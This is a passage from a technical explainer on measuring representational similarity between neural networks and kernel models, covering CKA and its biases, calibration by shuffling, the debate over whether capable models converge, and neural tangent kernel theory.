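For the comparison with a hidden layer, σ should be the value the kernel model uses, which its designers usually choose by validation error. Tuning σ to maximise CKA would instead test whether some Gaussian kernel resembles the layer. Reporting CKA at half and twice the chosen σ would also show how much the score depends on σ.

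CKA can also apply a Gaussian kernel to the network's activations instead of using inner products. Kornblith and colleagues set the kernel's bandwidth, σ, to a fraction of the median distance between activations, so multiplying all activations by a constant still has no effect. A small fraction emphasises near neighbours, while a large one emphasises the overall layout.

### The layer-matching test

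The main evidence that CKA detects real similarity is the test described earlier, which checks whether a layer's closest match in another network is the layer in the same position. The ten convolutional networks in the test classified CIFAR-10 images with an average accuracy of 89.4%, and Kornblith and colleagues left out their pre-output activations.

They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers in its encoder. Representations can be taken from four places within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8% for the transformers.

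| Layers matched correctly (%) | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
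| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

Linear CKA is linear HSIC with normalisation, which raised accuracy from 22% to 99%. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations can score highly with every other layer. The narrowest bandwidth did worse than the other two in both kinds of network. In transformers, linear CKA had no advantage over the CCA-based measures, so its lead in convolutional networks doesn't show that it is better in general.

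The test only requires the right layer to score higher than the wrong ones, so it doesn't establish whether a value of 0.6 is high or low. All the networks in the test also had the same design, so each layer had a correct match in the other networks. The kernel model's single hidden layer has no natural counterpart among the network's four.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks that differed in depth or training data. When the depths differed, the extra layers of the deeper network fell between those of the shallower one. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks. This suggests that training, and not only the shared architecture, made the early layers similar.

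### Transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known use of CKA across model families is *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021). It compared four vision transformers with two residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts around groups of layers. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of an image, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any of them in its first layer. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images.

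Calculating CKA for every pair of layers on one large Gram matrix would take a lot of compute. HSIC was instead estimated on batches of 1,024 images, as in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), and averaged over 20 samples of 10,240 images each. Batches as small as 128 gave practically the same result.

The lower half of the residual network's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's highest layers had no close counterpart in the residual network. In one pair of models, the lowest 60 layers of the residual network produced representations like those in the lowest 25 or so of the transformer (counting intermediate steps such as normalisation as layers).

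Raghu and colleagues then tested whether the transformer's attention heads could explain the difference. Each layer has several heads, some gathering information from nearby patches and others from across the whole image. The researchers took groups of heads from the first block, ordered from most local to most global, and computed each group's CKA with the residual network's lower layers. CKA fell steadily as the heads became more global. This makes the explanation more convincing than the layer comparison alone would, because it ties the difference to a specific part of the architecture. They suspect a different cause for the highest layers, which mainly process a special classification token that the residual network does not have.

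Comparing the digit classifiers in the same way would give just four values, one for each hidden layer of the network against the kernel. If the labels gradually move the network's representations away from pixel similarity, these values should fall with depth while each layer's CKA with the label matrix rises. Lu and colleagues ran their experiment before CKA came into use for networks, and they don't report these values.

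Later studies reach different conclusions about how much architecture matters. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) compared a small set of residual networks, vision transformers and vision-language models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The transformer-based models formed one cluster and the convolutional networks formed a looser one, with low CKA between the two. In a further analysis of 21 model pairs, CKA and Procrustes gave markedly conflicting results for four.

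*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 data sets. It found that the models clustered by training objective (learning from class labels, from image-text pairs, or from images alone), with no obvious clustering by architecture. Linear CKA and Gaussian CKA with a narrow bandwidth gave strongly correlated results, so the choice of kernel doesn't explain the disagreement with Sirikova and Chan. The larger sample makes this study stronger evidence, but here too the groups differ in more than one way. For example, only image-text models had trained on the very largest collections.

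The similarity between two models' representations may depend partly on depth. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) compares language models that also process images. Their visual representations depended heavily on the architecture at layer 1, but were much more alike at layer 30 for almost all pairs of models.

A deep network and a kernel model trained on the same labels have the same objective but different architectures. If the objective matters most, their pre-output activations should be fairly similar, while the kernel's Gram matrix could differ from the hidden layers by any amount.

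CKA also depends on the choice of images. The similarities between the 64 models on one data set had an average correlation of 0.76 with those on another, so a ranking of model pairs carries over only partly. Many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet, which covers a thousand varied classes, but accurate models were almost always similar on data sets from a single domain, such as flowers. Handwritten digits are closer to a single domain, so a high CKA between two digit classifiers would be weaker evidence that networks and kernel models generally learn alike than the same value on ImageNet.

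## When does a similarity score mislead?

Two classifiers trained on the same labels can get a high similarity score even if they have nothing else in common. Wide layers, small samples and a search over many layers also raise the score, and a few unusual images can dominate it. Most of these problems can be corrected, but the score is still hard to interpret without knowing how similar two networks of the same design are.

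### What the labels alone produce

Suppose two digit classifiers each compute ten scores per image, and we subtract the mean of each image's scores. Each score vector is then the sum of a class code, shared by all images of the same digit, and random noise. The correct digit's score is on average 1 higher than the other nine, which gives the class code a variance of 0.1 in each of nine directions. The noise adds a variance of 0.01 per direction and is independent between the models, so the models have only the labels in common.

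In each of the nine directions, the covariance between the models is 0.1 and each model's variance is 0.11. Every canonical correlation is therefore 0.1/0.11 = 0.91, and linear CKA is (9 × 0.1²)/(9 × 0.11²) = 0.83.

More noise lowers both values but also causes classification errors. If the noise is Gaussian, the error rate can't exceed the value in the last column.

| Noise variance | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Error limit (%) |
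|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.83 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 11 |

Lu and colleagues' digit classifiers have error rates of 0.69% and 0.85%, close to the middle row. At that accuracy, labels alone could account for a CKA of 0.44. They could account for more if a few hard images cause most of the errors, because the other images would then have less noise.

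Comparing only the within-class parts of the scores removes the class code. For 10,000 images, CKA then falls to about 0.001 and the mean canonical correlation to at most about 0.03. This comparison is also more sensitive to real similarity. If the two models' noise had a correlation of 0.5 in each direction, ordinary CKA would rise only from 0.83 to 0.91, while within-class CKA would rise from 0 to 0.25.

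Two models can show within-class similarity just because the same images are hard for both, without having learned the same features. For example, a badly written 4 may get a low score for "4" from almost any classifier.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) mentions a related method from Cui and colleagues (2022) that uses regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics from CKA. One could do the same for labels by regressing each Gram matrix on the label matrix and comparing the residuals. But the label matrix has the same value for every pair of different digits, so the regression would not remove the similarity that arises because both models place 4s closer to 9s than to 0s. Subtracting class means removes that similarity too.

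Removing pixel similarity would discard too much of a kernel model's representation. The Gram matrix of a wide Gaussian kernel consists almost entirely of pixel similarity, so hardly anything would be left to compare.

### Width and sample size

Unrelated representations also get a CKA above zero, because covariances computed from a finite sample are never exactly zero. If the units of two layers are independent and have variance 1, the squared covariance between two units averages 1/(n − 1) over n inputs. CKA's numerator is the sum of these squared covariances, so with d₁ units in one layer and d₂ in the other, it averages d₁d₂/(n − 1). From this, Gröger and colleagues derive a chance level of order d/n for layers of width d.

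Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact version. If one keeps both Gram matrices and pairs the inputs at random, the average CKA is

√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the participation ratios of the centred matrices. The chance level therefore depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and its width only sets an upper limit.

The pre-output activations of the digit classifiers have a participation ratio of at most 9, so their chance level on 10,000 images is at most 0.0009. The chance level can be much higher for hidden layers. For two independent layers, each with d uncorrelated units of equal variance, it is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of images. With 2,000 units per layer, that is 0.17 for 10,000 images and 0.67 for 1,000.

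A very narrow Gaussian kernel has a participation ratio of almost n − 1. Its actual CKA with a network layer equals the value the formula gives, so the score is no higher than chance.

Training can also change the chance level. Suppose a kernel has a participation ratio of 400, and training lowers a network layer's ratio from 100 to 9. On 1,000 images, the chance level falls from 0.20 to 0.06. Some of the drop in the layer's CKA with the kernel would then come from the lower chance level rather than from a change in how closely the layer's grouping of images matches the kernel's.

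Width also inflates the score when two layers do share some signal. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers whose units are half shared signal and half independent noise, so CKA computed on unlimited inputs would be 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the layers get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1, because with very many independent units all inputs end up about equally far apart and both Gram matrices approach the identity.

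The same raw score can be too low if the units are a random sample. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) treats units as draws from a large population and compares the kernels that the full population would give. Two independent layers of uncorrelated Gaussian units then have the same underlying kernel, so the correct CKA is 1. The measured value is again about d/(n + d), or 0.17 for d = 2,000 units and n = 10,000 images. That is far too low as an estimate for the population, but too high as a comparison of these particular units, which are unrelated.

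The first view fits a trained network, whose units are all available, and the second fits random Fourier features, which are a sample by design. For Gaussian-distributed features, Xiong and colleagues find that sampling divides CKA by about √((1 + P₁/D₁)(1 + P₂/D₂)), where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of features. If this also holds for cosine features, the CKA between two draws of 150,000 features for a very narrow kernel would be about 0.94 on 10,000 images, but only about 0.17 with 2,000 features per draw. Calculating the Gram matrix directly from the kernel function avoids this sampling error.

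### Counting shared neighbours

Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, has a chance level that doesn't depend on width. It finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in both representations and averages the fraction that the two lists share. For unrelated representations of n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1), because each neighbour in one list has that probability of being in the other. With k = 10 and 10,000 images, that is about 0.001.

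A similarity score based on nearest neighbours is convenient for Gaussian kernels because it doesn't depend on the bandwidth σ. The squared distance between two images in the kernel's feature space is 2 − 2k(x, y), which always grows with their pixel distance, so the nearest neighbours are the same as in pixel space for every σ. CKA with a network layer, by contrast, can vary greatly with σ.

Shared labels also affect this measure. If both classifiers separate the ten digits, all the neighbours of an image come from its own class of about 1,000 images. Two models with nothing else in common would then share about 10/999, or 1%, of their neighbours, which is ten times the usual chance level.

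### Searching over layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even when the models are unrelated, the highest of these scores is above their average. Gröger and colleagues prove that for M pairs of layers, this excess is at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ describes how much scores vary by chance.

If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of four is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 layer pairs, and the highest score among them is about 4 standard deviations above the mean. The effect is smaller in practice because real layers resemble their neighbours.

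The digit network has only four hidden layers to compare with the kernel, but every other choice increases the number of scores. Trying three bandwidths for each layer gives 12 scores, and the highest would be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

### Bias one can remove and bias one can't

Much of CKA's bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each input meets itself. A corrected estimate of HSIC sets these diagonals to zero. Let K° and L° be the resulting matrices, and define

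- A as the sum of K°ᵢⱼL°ᵢⱼ over all pairs,
- B as the sum of all entries of K° times the sum of all entries of L°,
- C as the sum, over all rows i, of the total of row i in K° times the total of row i in L°.

The corrected estimate is

[A + B/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2C/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The unbiased estimate of HSIC equals the true HSIC on average over random samples of inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in its numerator and denominator. Shi and colleagues show that when the two models' representations are paired at random, debiased CKA averages exactly zero, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n images, or 0.00014 for 10,000 images.

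However, a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in all cases when one samples the units. Their proof uses two uncorrelated response patterns with the same variance. All units of system 1 have the first pattern. Each unit of system 2 has the first pattern with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The true CKA is then

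p / √(2p² − 2p + 1).

If we sample N units from system 2, only the number with the first pattern tells us about p. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The formula above is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can match it over any range of p. The same example shows that the squared Procrustes distance, which equals 2 − 2√p here, has no unbiased estimator either.

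Centered kernel distance (CKD) avoids the ratio. Its square is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L),

and a sum of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased. If the units are also a sample, the two self-comparisons must skip every pair in which a unit meets itself. The variance of this estimate is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where ε adds up 1/n and one over each system's number of units. The dimension of the inputs doesn't appear in the rate. Adding images alone eventually stops helping if the number of sampled units stays small, so Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling about as many units as inputs.

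CKD depends on scale, which is a drawback when comparing a network with a kernel model. Doubling all of a model's scores multiplies its Gram matrix by four. The squared distance between the model and its doubled copy is then nine times HSIC(K, K), even though the two models always give the same answers. Rescaling both representations first would solve this, but it brings back division by an estimated quantity. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not recommend CKD as a general replacement for CKA.

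### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It estimates the chance level by breaking the link between the two models' inputs:

1. Compute the similarity s between the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each image in one model meets a random image in the other, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this 200 times.
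3. Sort all 201 values and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.
5. Count how many shuffled values are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by 201 to get a p-value.

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.17 becomes 0.13/0.83 = 0.16. A perfect score stays at 1. If a study reports the highest score over many layers, step 2 must apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model and take the highest score again. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest value still inflates the result.

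On artificial data with unrelated representations, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for all widths and sample sizes, and the test gave false alarms at most 5% of the time. When the representations did share a signal, calibrated CKA closely matched an existing debiased version of CKA.

Shuffling all the inputs is too weak a test for two models trained on the same labels. It destroys the match between labels along with everything else, so it only tests whether the models are related at all. Any two competent digit classifiers will pass. In the example with independent noise, the threshold would be about 0.001, and the calibrated CKA would still be 0.83.

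It is better to shuffle within classes, so that each 4 in one model is paired with a random 4 in the other, and each 9 with a random 9. This keeps the similarity that comes from the labels and removes only the link between individual images. In the example, the shuffled scores would also be about 0.83, so the calibrated score would usually be zero. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle for grouped inputs, though they don't discuss class labels.

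A significant result from this test still doesn't mean much. It shows that the models represent individual images similarly in some way the labels don't explain, which is almost certain when both models take the same pixels as input.

### Do capable models converge?

The largest current dispute about similarity scores depends on these corrections. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models become more alike as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues reexamined the evidence by comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on the same 1,024 images and their captions. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, so the scores expected by chance were probably high.

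The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the language models' capability. (The Procrustes result uses only four of the vision models.)

| Correlation with capability | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The tendency for similarity to grow with capability largely disappeared for measures that use all the distances between inputs, but survived for measures based on nearest neighbours. All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, so the dispute is only about whether similarity grows with capability. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models become alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

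You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the share of links that two models have in common also increased with capability.

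They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in distance cuts the weight to about 0.39, the local measure fell to 39% of its original value and the global one to 35%. The trend with capability also became flatter, which is better evidence because such a penalty always lowers the scores somewhat. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

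Shi and colleagues questioned both papers in October. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no established trend.

Their objection to the calibration is that the highest score over all layers has a threshold close to the highest chance level of any layer. If larger models have layers with more effective dimensions, this threshold can grow faster than the score itself. They measured the trend with model size in four families of language models:

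| Trend of CKA with size | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so their trends are weak evidence. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

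The two groups also disagree about how much calibration changes the trend in debiased CKA. It should have little effect, because the chance level of debiased CKA is zero for every layer. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all pairs, whereas Shi and colleagues, in the later paper, measured it within families. Neither group explains the discrepancy.

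Nearest-neighbour scores can also mislead, because they depend on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models and found that the median score for k = 10 fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. Scores stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images, at least for k = 10 and k = 100.

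### Outliers and small directions

Preprocessing can also reverse these trends. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours when they clipped extreme activations and scaled each vector to unit length. When they only scaled the vectors, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values can therefore reverse the trend, even for the nearest-neighbour measure, which ignores exact distances.

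Extreme inputs can have the same effect on CKA. Suppose a representation of 10,000 images varies equally in nine directions, and a copy differs only in that 100 of the images, ten per digit, are moved along a new direction by 5.8 times the typical length of a centred vector. The move adds a matrix to the copy's Gram matrix with about the same Frobenius norm as the original, and CKA between the two representations falls from 1 to about 0.71. If the output weights on the new direction are zero, every answer stays the same. CCA stays at 1, and nearest-neighbour overlap falls only to about 0.98 because 99% of the images did not move.

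Outliers can also raise CKA. If the same few images are far from all others in both models, they dominate both Gram matrices, and CKA approaches 1 even if the models represent the remaining images differently.

Conversely, a high CKA can hide a change that matters, because CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. If a representation has two uncorrelated columns and the second has a tenth of the first one's variance, deleting the second still gives a CKA of 0.995 with the original, even if a later layer needs that column to tell 4s from 9s.

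No single measure handles all of these cases. The ReSi benchmark tests measures on networks with known differences, such as training on partly random labels or on inputs with an added shortcut. A good measure should rate networks trained the same way as more alike than networks trained differently. No measure did best on all of the benchmark's tests.

### How similar are two networks of the same design?

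A within-class CKA of 0.4 between a network and a kernel model is low if two networks with different starting weights score 0.9 with each other, but unremarkable if they also score 0.4.

This baseline depends on how one trains the networks. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy data sets from the same source. For a two-layer linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived a correlation between the learned representations of

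S / (S + 1/(α − 1)),

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of examples per input dimension. With S = 1, the correlation is 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. It falls to zero as α approaches 1, the point at which the network can just fit all its training data exactly. Nonlinear networks and real classification tasks showed a similar dip. Greater similarity did not always go with lower error, so matching the accuracy of two groups of models doesn't guarantee a fair baseline. The baseline networks need the same training data and settings as the network in the comparison.

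Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure may matter little for hard tasks. They prove that if two networks have no superfluous units for a sufficiently hard task, and a linear map connects them at two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also match, apart from scale. This result offers little help with the digit classifiers, because a kernel model with 150,000 random cosines is far from minimal and has no second hidden layer to compare.

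### A protocol for one network and one kernel model

For the digit classifiers, the following procedure would avoid most of these errors.

1. Train five networks from different starting weights and five kernel models with different random features, all on the same images. Use validation data to choose settings that give both families about the same accuracy.
2. Before computing any similarity, decide which stage, images and measures to use. The pre-output activations on the 10,000 test images are the best choice because they reflect what both models learned and have a low chance level.
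3. Subtract each row's mean and then each class's mean. Also report the scores without the second step, to show how much similarity comes from the labels.
4. Compute debiased linear CKA and the correlation between matching columns, which reveals swapped classes. Add nearest-neighbour overlap, and state k and the number of images.
5. Shuffle the images within each class 200 times to check that the similarity exceeds chance.
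6. Repeat the calculation without the 1% of images that have the longest score vectors. If the result changes much, outliers are responsible.
7. Compare the 25 pairs of a network and a kernel model with the 10 pairs of networks and the 10 pairs of kernel models. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in several of them, so estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models.

Equal similarity in step 7 would not mean that the families have learned the same thing. Kernel models with many random features learn nearly the same function every time, whereas each network has quirks that come from its starting weights. Suppose these quirks are independent noise with the same variance in every direction, and two networks have a CKA of 0.64. A kernel model that had learned exactly what the networks have in common would then have a CKA of √0.64 = 0.8 with each of them. If the measured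 value is only 0.64, the kernel model has not learned exactly what they have in common, even though it is as similar to each network as they are to each other.

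## Why would networks and kernel models learn different features?

The most likely reason is that the labels shape a network's features but not a kernel model's. Researchers can test this with very wide networks. If they train such a network in small enough steps, its features hardly change, and it behaves like a kernel model with its own kernel. Any advantage an ordinary network has over this kernel model must come from something the kernel model lacks, and learned features are the main candidate. Researchers have also built kernel models that learn features, and on some tasks these features are nearly the same as those in a network's first layer.

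### A very wide network is a kernel model

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output,

f(x) = (a₁g(w₁·x) + … + aₘg(wₘ·x)) / √m,

where the weights start as random numbers of about size 1. Let θ stand for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as the weights stay close to where they started,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f holds the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model in θ. Its features are the derivatives at the starting weights, so they don't depend on the labels. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied the inner product of these features,

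κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which gave the kernel its name.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, write the kernel out for a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For one output and with the scaling above, it is the average over all hidden units of

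g(wᵢ·x) g(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² (x·x′) [unit i is active for both inputs],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product of activations comes from training the output weights. On its own it would be the kernel of a model with a frozen hidden layer, like the digit classifier with 150,000 random cosines. The part with x·x′ comes from training the hidden layer.

The kernel also controls how training proceeds. With squared error and very small steps, the output for an input x changes at a rate proportional to

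−[κ(x, x₁)(f(x₁) − y₁) + … + κ(x, xₙ)(f(xₙ) − yₙ)].

An error on one training image changes the score of another image in proportion to the kernel value κ between them. If κ stays constant, training leads to kernel regression with κ.

Width keeps κ constant. Each derivative contains a factor of 1/√m, so each weight moves by roughly 1/√m during training. A weight of size 1 moves by about 2% in a layer of 2,000 units and by about 0.1% in a layer of a million. Together, the m units can still change the output by m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to fit the labels. But κ is an average over the units, so it hardly changes when each unit hardly moves. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the 2018 theorem that, as all layers grow wider, the kernel converges to one that depends on the number of layers and stays the same throughout a bounded training time.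 Training then becomes a convex problem, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

### A kernel that moves towards the labels

Helias and colleagues use the common term "lazy learning" for training in which the weights stay near their starting values. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) concluded that infinitely wide Bayesian networks can't learn representations because their kernel is fixed in advance. In the feature-learning regime, by contrast, the tangent kernel changes substantially during training.

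Which regime a network is in depends on how its output is scaled as well as on its width. Dividing the sum over the m units by m instead of √m makes each unit's contribution so small that the unit has to change by an amount comparable to its own size before the output can fit the labels. With a suitably larger learning rate, the features therefore keep changing during training even in an infinitely wide network.

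Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the first step of this movement exactly. Their networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function g. In the limit of infinite width, a hidden layer's Gram matrix starts out equal to the inputs' Gram matrix K, and one step of training turns it into

K + c (Ky)(Ky)ᵀ,

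where y holds the labels. The number c grows with the square of the step size and with depth. For the first four layers it is in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 : 30.

The earlier example with two 4s (images 1 and 2) and two 9s (images 3 and 4) shows what the extra term does. When stroke thickness dominated, image 1 had similarities of 5, −3, 3 and −5 to the four images, and its nearest neighbour was a 9. With labels of 1 for a 4 and −1 for a 9, Ky is (4, 4, −4, −4). For c = 0.5, the step adds 8 to the similarity between images of the same digit and subtracts 8 from the similarity between images of different digits. Image 1 now has similarities of 13, 5, −5 and −13, and its nearest neighbour is the other 4, whereas a fixed kernel's similarities would not change in response to the labels.

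A kernel that moves towards the labels does not necessarily predict better. Bhandarkar and Hanin show that if the penalty stays the same, ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would give the same answers as before. For regression, they prove that the step does not improve on a well-tuned fixed kernel when the inputs vary equally in all directions. It helps when the inputs vary strongly along one direction, that direction predicts the target, and the noise is not too large. These results cover a single step in a linear network, so they describe only the beginning of feature learning.

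### Networks against their own kernels

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how quickly a practical network's kernel becomes useful. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the data). They then replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point and trained only that from then on. Switching at epoch 0 gives the ordinary tangent kernel, while switching later gives one that training has already adapted to the data.

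After three to four epochs, the adapted kernel's test error was at most a third of the original kernel's. After 30 to 90 epochs, the adapted kernel performed about as well as the network did after its full 200 epochs. The kernel changed rapidly at first and then at a slow, steady rate. Most of the useful feature learning therefore happened early.

The large steps that practitioners use do not fully explain this. Fort and colleagues also trained the real network with very small steps from each switching point, and it still did better than the linear model during the first few epochs. The kernel theory therefore fails for this network even with tiny steps, because the network's width is finite.

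The early phase of training also influences which kernel the network ends up with. Fort and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained network and trained them on the data in different random orders. The two copies' final kernels differed more when the copies were made early in training than when they were made late.

However, networks that learn features do not always outperform kernels. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three network designs on CIFAR-10 with the kernels of their infinitely wide versions. It tested the tangent kernel and a simpler kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer. The accuracies in the table are for kernels with regularised whitening, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels.

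| Design | Tangent kernel (%) | Last-layer kernel (%) | How finite networks compared with kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 59.7 | 59.7 | worse, but about equal after averaging several networks |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 69.8 | 69.4 | worse at first, better with weight decay and early stopping |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 83.2 | 83.5 | better |

Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs raised the best kernel accuracy for the three designs to 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8%. The last-layer kernel usually matched or beat the tangent kernel, so including the earlier layers' derivatives adds little or nothing when the features stay fixed.

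The fully connected result fits the first comparison on CIFAR-10, where the kernel model was slightly ahead of the network. Lee and colleagues attribute this disadvantage of fully connected networks mainly to randomness from the starting weights, which averaging removes. Learned features evidently didn't make up for that randomness in this design. The convolutional results give reason not to generalise from this. A large step size, weight decay and early stopping all make a network behave less like its kernel model, and in the design without pooling, weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 percentage points.

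The most accurate kernel that Lee and colleagues list reached 89.8%, but its designers had tuned it on the test images, and no finite network corresponds to it. The newer networks mentioned earlier are much more accurate, although part of the difference comes from better architectures and training methods.

### A target that depends on a few inputs

The advantage of learned features can be far larger than on photographs. Suppose each input consists of d random numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. There are

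N = d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1) / k!

possible targets, or 230,300 for d = 50 and k = 4. A simple counting argument shows that a fixed kernel such as the Gaussian needs a number of examples comparable to N.

1. By the representer theorem, the kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). These functions span a space of at most n dimensions, which does not depend on the labels.
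2. The N possible targets all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of any one function with all N targets therefore add up to at most 1.
3. The space from step 1 has at most n perpendicular directions. Added up over all N targets, the shares of variance it can capture come to at most n, so the average share is at most n/N.
4. A Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, which stay the same if we reorder the inputs. Averaged over random training sets, no target is therefore easier than another, and the kernel misses at least 1 − n/N of the variance for every target.

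The argument applies to any kernel that ignores the order of the inputs. These kernels include the Laplacian kernel with absolute differences and every rotation-invariant kernel, such as the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

| Inputs in the product (of 50) | Possible targets | Examples | Share of variance a fixed kernel misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | at least 59% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | at least 74% |
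| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 | at least 78% |

The labels contain enough information long before that. A wrong product has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of matching 30 random labels, so with 30 examples one could almost certainly find the right four inputs by trying all 230,300 combinations. Once those inputs are known, there are only 16 input patterns to learn. A fixed kernel can't use this because it can't ignore the other 46 inputs.

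Networks find a pure product hard too, since no single input is correlated with the label and the first training steps have little to go on. They do better on a staircase, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

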